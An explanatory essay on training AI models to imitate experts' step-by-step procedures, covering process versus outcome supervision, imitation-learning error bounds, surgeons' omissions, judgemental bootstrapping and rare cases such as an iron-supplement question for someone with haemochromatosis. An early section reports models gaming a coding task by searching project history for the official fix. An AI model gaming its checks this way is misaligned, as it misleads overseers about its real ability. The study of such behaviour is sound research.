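# Imitation of step-by-step expert procedures and the loss of expert judgement in rare cases

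## What it means to train a model on an expert's steps

An AI model gets most of its abilities from examples and feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers who want a model to do expert work, such as judging medical studies or repairing software, can train it on experts' answers and also on the steps experts take to reach them. A *procedure* is an ordered set of such steps, including the points where the expert has to make a choice. *Decomposition* means dividing a task into smaller steps that each make sense on their own. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from the research organisation Ought, calls programs that describe such a division "recipes".

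People can read a step and object to it, which is harder to do with an answer alone. But fixed steps can be wrong for unusual cases, so an experienced doctor changes, skips or replaces them when she notices something odd about a patient. This ability to recognise an odd case and adapt to it is *expert judgement*, and a written list of steps may contain very little of it.

### Process and outcomes

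Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end is *outcome supervision*, in which developers give training feedback only on the final result and adjust the whole system until its results score well. At the other end is *process supervision*, in which they give feedback on each step of the work, using steps that people can understand. An AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn from the returns its decisions brought in, while one trained on process would imitate decisions that looked good to a careful human supervisor beforehand. Many systems fall in between.

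One of Ought's two reasons for preferring process to results is that results are often unavailable for long tasks. Nobody can train a forecaster of a vaccine's effects over thirty years by waiting thirty years to grade each forecast, and government policy and theoretical research pose much the same problem. People do trust some work of this kind before they see how it turns out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, though they had no earlier telescopes of the same kind to judge by.

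The other reason is that a system can game a measure of results. Training favours whatever raises the score, including tricks that the developers did not want. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for it, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this happens because a reward for matching the final answer does not distinguish an answer that a model derived from one that it found by guessing and checking.

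Both reasons depend on somebody being able to supply good steps. One commenter on Ought's post doubted this, arguing that the right processes do not yet exist for models to follow and that a fixed process might limit what a model can do. Another suspected that a human-written system of several thousand lines is harder to predict than one optimised for a known result in a known environment, in which case people should spend their limited time specifying the result better. A further comment, in support of Ought, was that if developers tune a system on results alone, without knowing how it gets them, it may go wrong once cases stop resembling those in training. The first and last comments matter most for rare cases, and both seem right. People can inspect the steps when a case is strange, but those steps include only what somebody thought to write.

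### Imitating steps, grading steps, joining modules

Developers can put expert steps to use in three ways. The simplest is to have the model copy them. *Imitation learning* is training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator did, and its plainest form, *behaviour cloning*, has the model predict the demonstrator's next action. With language models the usual technique is *supervised fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on example responses that it learns to reproduce. *RASFT* (2026) states the standard objective for a set of problems with solutions that experts wrote out:

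$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the next word or word fragment of the expert's solution, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything the expert wrote before it, and π is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, assigns to *y*ₜ. Training changes θ to make the expert's text as probable as possible, and every fragment counts equally. *RASFT* points out that the expert's solution is only one possible path to the answer, but the objective treats it as the only one. Considerations that the expert weighed but never wrote down add nothing to the sum.

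The same method works for models that take actions as well as write text. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes a common setup in which each demonstration records the instruction, the expert's actions and what the expert saw after each one. A passage of reasoning comes before each action, and the model learns to produce the next step from everything that precedes it. A model's *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps it writes before its answer or action.

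A model can also learn by making its own attempts while people grade each step, rather than by copying an expert's steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach, called process supervision, with outcome supervision on school arithmetic. Human annotators read the model's solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. All steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. A second model, called a reward model, then learned to predict the labels so that it could score steps no human had read. Such scores can be used to pick the best of many attempts, or as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things itself and receives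 a reward for good attempts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes later automated and semi-automated ways of producing the labels, with some loss of fidelity. Unlike copying, grading lets a person approve a sound step that no demonstrator took, but it needs a grader who can tell when a step is unsound in the case at hand.

The remaining option is to train a separate module for each step and then join them. For answering questions from the web, Ought suggests one network that turns questions into search queries, another that picks out the relevant extracts and a third that condenses long answers, each trained on its own human demonstrations or feedback. A developer might also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another model or of a larger system, to make a module cheap enough to run. Ought warns that the modules keep their separate meanings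 only as long as nobody trains the joined system end to end on its final results.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, built pipelines of this sort for Elicit, Ought's assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Most of their modules were prompts to a general language model, but for some steps they tried small models trained for the task. One such step was finding the sentences that state how many participants kept to a treatment. Fine-tuning on expert-checked examples raised accuracy on this step from 72% to 94%.

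Their work also shows why readable steps are useful. To decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo, the researchers wrote down two lines of reasoning from their own reading of papers. One went through the groups of participants in the trial, the other through each paragraph of the paper. Together they raised accuracy from 71% to 98% on 48 trials. When the researchers inspected the intermediate answers, they found that almost all of the gain came from the paragraphs, while the reasoning about groups had kept ending in "unclear". People can trace a gain to particular steps in a chain of modules, because a later module sees only what an earlier one passes on, but they cannot verify that a written step in a single model's reasoning trace had any influence on the answer.

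### Should I take iron supplements?

Ought illustrates process supervision with a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm. In slightly condensed form, the procedure runs:

1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, for what benefit, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Screen each study. Does it address this question or a close relative, and was the population studied similar to me? Is it a randomised controlled trial (one in which chance decides who gets which treatment) or an analysis of several such trials? Is the risk of bias acceptable?
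4. Throw out every study that fails any of these checks.
5. Synthesise the remaining studies into an answer.
6. If none remain, relax the question and return to the search.

Ought admits that this process is far from great. It is still close to what a sensible layperson would do, and it works in ordinary cases.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman who gives blood feels tired and knows from a test that her iron is low. A search for evidence might turn up two trials. In *The Effect of Parenteral or Oral Iron Supplementation on Fatigue*, Macher, Herster and colleagues (2020) gave iron to 176 blood donors with low iron stores, who reported clearly less fatigue about two to three months later. That trial had no placebo group, so the screening for bias should count against it. In *Clinical evaluation of iron treatment efficiency*, Waldvogel, Pedrazzini and colleagues (2012) compared iron with a placebo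 in 154 women who had just given blood. After four weeks, the two groups differed by 0.15 points on a ten-point scale of fatigue, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The woman gets a cautious answer, with reasons that anybody can check.

Another woman of the same age is just as tired, but she has haemochromatosis, an inherited condition in which iron slowly builds up in the body and can damage the liver, joints, pancreas and heart. NHS guidance lists constant tiredness among the common symptoms. Doctors usually advise people under treatment to avoid iron supplements, so the right advice for her is close to the opposite of the right advice for the first woman.

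One step of the procedure, "was the population studied similar to me?", could catch this. Both trials excluded people with haemochromatosis, but neither abstract mentions it, and Waldvogel and colleagues name the condition only once, between diabetes and pregnancy in a long list of exclusion criteria. Somebody who compares age, sex and tiredness will answer yes, while a specialist in iron disorders would compare iron stores and family history and answer no. Both are following the step as worded. In the first woman's case, both would have written "yes", so a model trained on records of ordinary cases gets no information about which comparison produced the answer.

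The second woman may also be unable to help, because she may not know of her condition. In *HFE genotypes, haemochromatosis diagnosis and clinical outcomes at age 80 years*, Lucas, Atkins and colleagues (2024) studied 451,270 British volunteers of broadly European ancestry, of whom 2,902, or about 1 in 155, carried two copies of the main gene variant behind the condition. Not all of them fall ill. But at an average age of 57, only 12.1% of the men and 3.4% of the women with two copies had been diagnosed, while an estimated 56.4% and 40.5% would be by the age of 80. A training set of a thousand worked examples from people like these would include about six people with two copies, and quite possibly none who knew of the condition. Hers is therefore a *rare case*, meaning a case of a kind that seldom or never occurs in the training examples. A kind that never occurs there is *novel*.

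Strict screening alone would not fix the procedure either. Suppose the woman knows she has haemochromatosis and says so, and the screener reads every list of exclusions. No study would remain. The last step is then to relax the question and search again, and the natural way to relax "tired women with haemochromatosis" is to "tired women", which brings back the trials that excluded women like her. An expert would see that the lack of trials is informative, since investigators have good reason not to give iron to people who already store too much of it. The expert would drop the literature search and turn to blood tests and treatment.

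### Three kinds of unusual case

Unusual cases make different demands on a model, and some need only a *new combination of familiar steps*. Suppose every training example concerned a single treatment, and someone asks whether to take iron as pills or by infusion. The model has to search and screen once for each treatment, then compare the two. It has practised each of these operations, but never in this arrangement.

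Other cases involve *a familiar plan with one unfamiliar step*. The trial by Macher and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned donors to pills or an infusion, so it qualifies as a randomised trial. But its finding on fatigue compares all the donors before and after treatment and does not use the random assignment. A model that has only screened trials with a placebo group can keep the whole plan, but it must judge the risk of bias in a way it has not seen.

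A woman who does not know she has haemochromatosis needs a different plan, one that starts with a blood test before anyone looks at studies. A model could carry out every step of the usual procedure correctly and still give her harmful advice.

Researchers have built close counterparts of these kinds into *out-of-distribution tests*, which use cases that differ in a known way from the training cases. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of letters with two operations. One moves each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other rotates the string by one position, which gives PPLEA. For a model trained on every pairing of the two operations except rotation followed by rotation, that pairing is a new combination of familiar steps. If a model has been trained only on the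 alphabet shift done twice, a shift together with a rotation includes one unfamiliar step.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tests new combinations, here of mathematical skills that a model has learned separately, and adds problems that reward a change of strategy. In one of these, the model trains on counting the short words that a few given letters can form, which it can do by listing the cases. The test problem has words of any length *n*, and the neat solution is to count too many words and subtract the excess. Of the tests, this is the closest to a case that needs a different plan. However, listing cases is a clumsy method for the harder problem, whereas the literature search is a dangerous one for the woman with haemochromatosis, and the search never becomes difficult enough to warn anybody.

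A different plan can consist entirely of familiar steps. Ordering a blood test and reading the result are routine, and a model may have seen both many times in other settings, but it doesn't recognise that they are needed here. The boundaries between the kinds also depend on the training examples and on how detailed the written procedure is. If Ought's list had begun with "measure the person's iron stores", the second woman's case would not have required a change of plan.

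## What experts leave out when they describe their work

A specialist may check every patient's iron stores before anything else, out of such long habit that she never thinks to include the step in a written procedure. Years of practice make the basic parts of a task automatic and blend the separate steps together, so an expert who tries to list them can report only the ones she still notices. These omissions are the first way a model that imitates her procedure can lose her judgement.

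*Cognitive task analysis* is a set of techniques for recovering such steps. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several: watching experts at work, having them think aloud, prompting their memory with probe questions, and reviewing critical incidents. An interviewer might pause a recording and ask what the expert was looking for at that moment and what would have made her act differently. The result is usually a list of steps and decisions, much the same as what a developer would want for training a model.

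### Surgeons teaching two procedures

Two small studies at the University of Southern California measured how much experienced surgeons leave out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera) to a junior doctor who only watched. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to add whatever was missing. The lead investigator then reviewed the films and interviewed the surgeons with probing questions. She used the interviews to build a checklist of 26 essential steps and a separate list of 16 decisions, and scored the films against both.

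| Share of the list covered while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps mentioned | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps with an explanation of how to do them | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions described | 43% | 25% | 38% |

Every surgeon mentioned a larger share of the steps than of the decisions. The decisions on the list include how hard the surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm, whether the patient is tolerating the examination, and whether the bowel is clean enough to see anything. The list also includes "Identify challenging patients", a short entry that covers most of expert judgement.

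The other study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), is about cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the operation on film and then gave interviews. The researchers brought in three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. In the often-quoted results, the experts omitted on average 10 pieces of knowledge (71%), 14 actions (51%) and 3.6 decisions (73%) while teaching.

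The figure for decisions therefore comes from three experts and five items, which gave 15 chances to mention a decision. The experts missed about 11. If they had mentioned three more, they would have left out decisions about as often as actions. They explained *how* to carry out an action only 13% of the time, so they left out technique even more often than decisions.

Still, both studies point the same way, plausibly because a surgeon's actions show on film but her decisions with an ordinary patient often change nothing visible. If she checks that the patient is coping and finds that he is, she carries on, and the recording looks the same as if she had never checked.

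The lists may understate what experts leave out, because experts supplied them and could not include a habit that none of them had noticed. They may also overstate it, because they pool the habits of several surgeons, and a surgeon who doesn't mention a step that only a colleague uses has not necessarily left out part of their own procedure. Sullivan and colleagues had only one interviewer and no established standard for comparison, so they could not tell whether someone else would have produced the same list. They also thought that their surgeons might have recalled more if a patient had been difficult or had unusual anatomy. Neither study tested this, so neither measures how much experts leave out about rare cases.

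Interviews recover a good part of what experts leave out. In the cricothyrotomy study, a typical expert described 20 of the 46 items unprompted and 31 with prompting. A third of the list was still missing after a structured interview, which is a reason to ask more people. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from the European and American societies for endoscopic surgery, typically calls for more than 15 experts and allows three to six months. Its interviewers also ask about errors the experts have made or seen and about common reasons for operating again. These questions are much more likely to bring up a rare case than a film of a routine operation is.

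The method is slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on a single procedure, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of focused expertise. But the method does seem to help human learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on it improved results by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect in educational research.

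### Whether expertise can be decomposed

Prompting experts can recover only what they can put into words. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus believed that experts cannot do this for much of their skill. They described five stages of learning: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) illustrates these with chess. The beginner applies strict rules to features that mean the same in any position, such as the number of pieces on each side. With experience, a player starts to see features that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side. Later the player sees the whole position as a matter of attacking or defending there, and for the expert "the right move just pops into his head".

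The Dreyfuses saw no reason to think that experts still use the rules they learned as beginners. An expert can recall those rules and follow them, but she then becomes as halting and clumsy as when she first learned them. The Dreyfuses also rejected Herbert Simon's idea that experts remember tens of thousands of situations and do what worked in the most similar ones. Somebody would have to specify which kind of similarity counts, and experts are not aware of using any.

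If the Dreyfuses are right, a surgeon describing her work in a cognitive task analysis may be reconstructing the rules she was once taught, and she may not follow steps at all when she operates. The surgical studies cannot rule this out, because they scored whether experts mentioned the items on a list and did not test whether those items guide what the experts do.

Ought's work on *factored cognition* starts from the opposite view, that people can divide difficult thinking into small tasks and still get good answers. The post *Intuition*, part of a series on the idea, quotes an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could look at a hard problem, see that the answer should be a continued fraction (a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator), ask himself which one, and find the answer. Ramanujan's description of this process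 doesn't sound like a series of small tasks.

The post replies that all thinking is like this. Nobody can observe the computation behind catching a ball or knowing that eight times five is forty. People speak of intuition only when they cannot explain a result afterwards. A mathematician who feels sure of a conjecture will call that intuition, but if she finds a short proof two minutes later, she will cite the proof, although it is not what convinced her. On this view, thought consists of operations, called *primitives*, whose inner workings are hidden from the thinker, and experts have bigger ones. A computer scientist may immediately know a high power of two that somebody else has to work out. Ramanujan's primitives were enormous, but each could still serve as a single step in a larger procedure.

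This keeps decomposition workable but weakens the reason for wanting it. From a written step such as "judge whether the anatomy is normal", a reader can learn that somebody made the judgement and what the answer was, but can't check how they reached it. *Intuition* also concedes that primitives come from talent and long experience. Many people who each spend a short time on a small task can start with an expert's primitives but can hardly add to them. Two procedures with identical wording may therefore perform quite differently on an unusual case, depending on who or what carries out the steps.

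The two camps disagree less about rare cases than about routine ones. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that skilled people facing an entirely novel situation fall back on detached problem-solving, and that this can be roughly described as reasoning from a theory. So an expert's thinking about a very odd case may be easier to write down than her everyday work. The hard part is capturing what made her stop and think, and an interviewer would do well to ask about that.

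#### The 1992 predictions

The Dreyfuses also predicted that neural networks, which learn from examples and so need no stated rules, would have trouble generalising. They retold what they called a legend about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well until the researchers took new photographs. In the original set, every picture with tanks came from a sunny day and every picture without them from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The Dreyfuses argued that two networks with different starting settings could agree on every training case and disagree completely on new ones. They proposed giving a network the concepts of a field before the bulk of its experience, as teachers do with human beginners. They thought this could produce expertise in an isolated field such as chess, but saw no ground for optimism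 about general artificial intelligence in the century to come.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by a route that had not been recommended. It learned from the rules and from playing against itself, with no human concepts or examples, and beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It did not play by recognition alone, because it combined a network's quick evaluation of positions with a search through possible moves. The pessimism about generality has held up less well, since single language models now do expert work in many fields. Those models had no separate stage for learning concepts either, although their training text is full of explanations as well as cases. The worry about generalisation has held up better. Its strong form, that no two networks generalise alike, was wrong, but networks that score equally well on familiar cases can still give different answers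 on unfamiliar ones.

### Formulas that outperform the experts they copy

Research on *judgemental bootstrapping* gives some reason to doubt that the expert's unspoken judgement is worth having, which both sides of that dispute assume. The researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's past judgements, without using the correct answers, and then uses the formula in place of the expert. This is about the simplest possible form of behaviour cloning, and the formula often does better than the expert it was fitted to.

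Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. This formula predicted the patients' actual diagnoses more accurately than the psychologist did for 25 of the 29 psychologists. The typical correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Even when Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula was more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

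The reason is that people are inconsistent. A clinician who is bored, tired or ill may rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, and these fluctuations can only lower her accuracy. A formula has no such fluctuations. It also has none of the clinician's knowledge that a weighted sum cannot express, such as the meaning of an unusual combination of scores. An identity known as the lens model equation separates the two effects:

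$$r_{\text{formula}} - r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e (1 - R_s) \;-\; C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

*r* is the correlation with the truth. *R*ₛ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the expert's judgements, and *R*ₑ how closely the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums, which measures how well the expert weights the evidence. *C* measures whether the expert's departures from her own formula tend to be in the right direction. The part before the minus sign is the gain from perfect consistency, and the part after it is the loss of valid judgement that the formula does not capture.

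Goldberg's averages were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. With these values, a formula's consistency adds about 0.072 to the correlation, and the judgement it leaves out takes away about 0.046. The psychologists knew something that their formulas left out, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed most of the inconsistency but kept that knowledge, and the average reached a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

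The psychologist Robyn Dawes took an even less flattering view of experts. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a case of graduate admissions in which an equally weighted combination of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of an applicant's college correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. The admissions committee's own judgement correlated 0.19. His earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reviews situations in which formulas whose weights were random except for their sign beat human judges and even the bootstrapped formulas fitted to those judges. If so, a bootstrapped formula owes little of its success to capturing the subtlety of an expert's judgement, and needs little more than somebody to choose sensible variables and decide whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

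Later reviews confirm the basic finding but suggest that it is weaker for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 task settings from 78 papers (249 settings in the 2008 journal version). The mean correlation with the truth was 0.64 for the formulas and 0.55 for the people. The gap was smaller when the judges had more expertise and when they had to find and interpret the evidence themselves instead of receiving it as numbers. *C*, the part that a weighted sum misses, averaged 0.17 in settings with experts and 0.03 in settings with novices.

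Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resemble real decisions and left out studies in which people received feedback. Formulas did better than people in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average advantage of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. These averages were too uncertain for Kaufmann and Wittmann to see clear evidence of a difference between the two groups. When they corrected for measurement error and similar flaws in a smaller set of studies, the overall advantage grew to 0.23.

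A formula that imitates an expert can thus perform better than the expert. But a correlation over hundreds of mostly ordinary patients hardly changes if the formula is badly wrong about two of them. Bootstrapping shows that most of what experts add to a simple rule is usually noise. The small remainder could still include the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who gathered the data that Goldberg used, had started this line of research with a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It reviewed some twenty studies and favoured the formulas. It also contains the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. A sociologist has an equation that gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still trust the equation's prediction.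 The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the sociologist's data included none.

People can predict without statistics that a professor with a broken leg is unlikely to go to the cinema, because they know that a broken leg makes it hard to go out anywhere. A new case like this is easy for a person because a general fact settles it and that fact is obvious. Most exceptions that experts believe they have found are less clear-cut. A clinician who overrides a formula whenever a patient seems special will sometimes identify a real exception, but will otherwise bring back the inconsistency that the formula had removed.

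Some people who override an algorithm are right much more often than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large American city deciding whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look inaccurate just because they released more people. They could also estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

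Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly seven in ten would have done better by overriding it at random. The remaining tenth, who beat the algorithm, had about as many years of experience as the others, so a court could not have identified them by seniority, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

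Angelova and colleagues also ran what was in effect a bootstrapping test, building a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of themselves, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the skilled judges did better than theirs, which suggests they drew on relevant facts outside the record. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while free before trial.

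Findings in other fields vary in a similar way. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the treatment guidelines. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines do not apply.

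These studies cover frequent overrides, few of which can have involved a fact as decisive as a broken leg, so they provide little evidence of how well experts handle truly rare facts. But they do show a risk in training a model on expert exceptions, because a model that copied every override in that court would learn mostly bad ones. The good overrides came largely from one judge in ten, and the facts behind them, such as a defendant's mental health, were often missing from the data available to an algorithm.

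## Why imitation is weakest where examples are few

Even if an expert wrote down everything she did, including every justified exception to the usual procedure, a model might not learn the exceptions. They are rare, so a set of demonstrations may contain only one or two examples of each, or none.

### The chance that a kind of case is missing

If a kind of case makes up a fraction *p* of an expert's work, a demonstration chosen at random shows something else with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent demonstrations all show something else is

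$$(1-p)^n$$

If a case comes up once in a thousand times, 2,000 demonstrations will contain two examples of it on average, but there is a 13.5% chance that they contain none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 demonstrations.

The woman with haemochromatosis belongs to an even rarer group. If the gene variant is equally common in both sexes, the figures for the British volunteers imply that only about one woman in 4,600 had two copies and a diagnosis. A thousand worked examples from women like the volunteers would have an 80% chance of including no one who knew she had the condition.

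Experts also deal with many rare kinds of case. If 100 kinds each come up once in a thousand cases, together they make up a tenth of the work. On average, 2,000 demonstrations will leave out 13 or 14 of these kinds, and about 1.35% of the cases the model later receives will be of a kind missing from the demonstrations. Statisticians call this share the *missing mass*. A kind with frequency *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to it after *n* demonstrations, which is largest when *p* is about 1/*n*. Much more common kinds almost always appear in training, and much rarer ones hardly ever come up afterwards. Collecting more demonstrations therefore shifts the problem to rarer kinds, and there may be a great many of those.

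The formula gives too favourable an estimate, because real demonstrations are seldom independent. If only one clinic in ten sees a certain kind of patient, and a developer collects records from three clinics picked at random, there is a 73% chance that the records include no such patients, however many records those clinics supply.

### What two examples are worth

Suppose the two expected examples do turn up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the aim of behaviour cloning as

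$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s, \pi)\right]$$

A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*, *s*. The expert's policy is π\*, and *d* describes how often the expert encounters each state. The penalty ℓ measures how far the model departs from the expert in a given state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest average penalty over the states the expert encounters. The earlier objective for written solutions is the special case in which the state is the problem plus the text so far.

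Each state counts in proportion to its frequency. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, always getting a one-in-a-thousand case wrong adds only 0.001 to a model's average penalty. Fixing that case would improve the average only as much as lowering the error rate on everything else by a tenth of a percentage point. The average also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake does, so advice that damages someone's liver counts the same as a clumsy search query. Ross and colleagues separate the true cost of an action from the penalty for departing from the expert, since developers often cannot observe the true cost.

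This low weight is probably only a small handicap for large language models, because they can often reproduce two odd examples without getting worse at the other 1,998. Their training penalty is also logarithmic, so it is large for confident mistakes. The penalty is 13.8 if the model gives the expert's next word a probability of one in a million, and 0.01 if it gives that word 99%. Training may well fit both examples, but two examples are seldom enough to determine why the expert did something different. If both patients happened to be smokers, the model may learn to make the exception for smokers.

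Developers can repeat rare examples or give them extra weight if they can recognise them, but they can't do this for a kind of case that has no examples.

### How one mistake leads to others

In a procedure with several steps, each action affects what comes next, and the expert's demonstrations include only the situations that followed from her own choices. A model can therefore turn an ordinary case into a novel one by making a mistake. If it enters a poor search query, for example, it gets a list of papers that she never had to screen, and it has no example of what she would do next.

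Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let *H* be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert encounters. The model's shortfall, meaning its expected total cost minus the expert's, then satisfies

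$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon H^2$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) informally derive a bound on a model's expected loss in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. If the model has probability ε of making a mistake at each of *H* steps, its first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case, it never recovers and loses that step and all the later ones, *H* − *t* + 1 in total. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of at most ε*H*².

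With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, a model that never recovers from a mistake loses about 11 steps on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average loss would be half a step. The loss also grows roughly with the square of the task's length when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 50 steps to 100 raises the expected loss nearly fourfold, from 1.3 steps to 4.9.

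Ross and colleagues point out that some problems reach this bound, but in many others mistakes do less harm. Suppose an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the resulting shortfall to some amount *u*. The total shortfall is then at most *u*ε*H*, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. However, ε is now the error rate in the states that the model reaches, which the expert's demonstrations don't measure.

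#### How many demonstrations it takes

Rajaraman and colleagues replaced the error rate with the amount of data. They proved that behaviour cloning satisfies

$$\text{expected shortfall} \lesssim \frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

where |*S*| is the number of possible states, *N* is the number of complete demonstrations, and the symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The result assumes a finite number of states, independent demonstrations, an expert who always does the same thing in the same state at the same step, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step that the learner never sees.

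*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, the follow-up by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), explains the formula in terms of missing examples. At each step, the chance that no demonstration shows what the expert would do is up to about |*S*|/*N*. By step *t*, the chance that the model has met such a gap is about |*S*|*t*/*N*. If it never recovers, adding these chances over all *H* steps gives a total on the order of |*S*|*H*²/*N*. A task with twice as many steps can therefore need four times as many demonstrations.

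In the worst case, no other way of learning improves on this, even one that can consult the expert along the way. Knowing how actions change the situation does help, because the learner can then plan a way back after a mistake. The 2021 paper shows that this knowledge reduces *H*² to *H* to the power of 3/2. In some small problems it falls further if the learner also knows that the expert's policy is the best possible. Without knowledge of consequences, knowing this about the expert brings no improvement in the worst case. Knowledge of consequences also lets people handle Meehl's broken leg without earlier examples.

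These bounds treat states as separate entries in a table, so nothing learned in one applies to another. Neural networks generalise between similar states, so they usually need far fewer demonstrations than the formula implies. But this generalisation is a problem for the second woman, because the model will probably give her the first woman's advice.

### When the length of a task matters

Later work has found that a long task can be harmless, moderately harmful or disastrous for an imitator, depending on the assumptions. The most encouraging result is from Foster, Block and Misra (2024). *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites it as evidence that length may do no harm if developers train with the logarithmic penalty, which is the usual one for language models.

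The logarithmic penalties in a demonstration add up to a penalty on the whole sequence of actions, so a model with a low total tends to reproduce the expert's complete runs. If 99% of its runs match the expert's, it loses at most 1% of what is at stake, however many steps the task has. For this to remove the dependence on the number of steps, *H*, the stakes of the whole task must not grow with its length. The model must also be able to apply one learned rule at every step, so that a demonstration with *H* steps provides *H* examples of it. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step, which is partly why their bound is so much worse. Neither condition helps with a kind of case missing from the demonstrations, because such cases can fall within the other 1% of runs.

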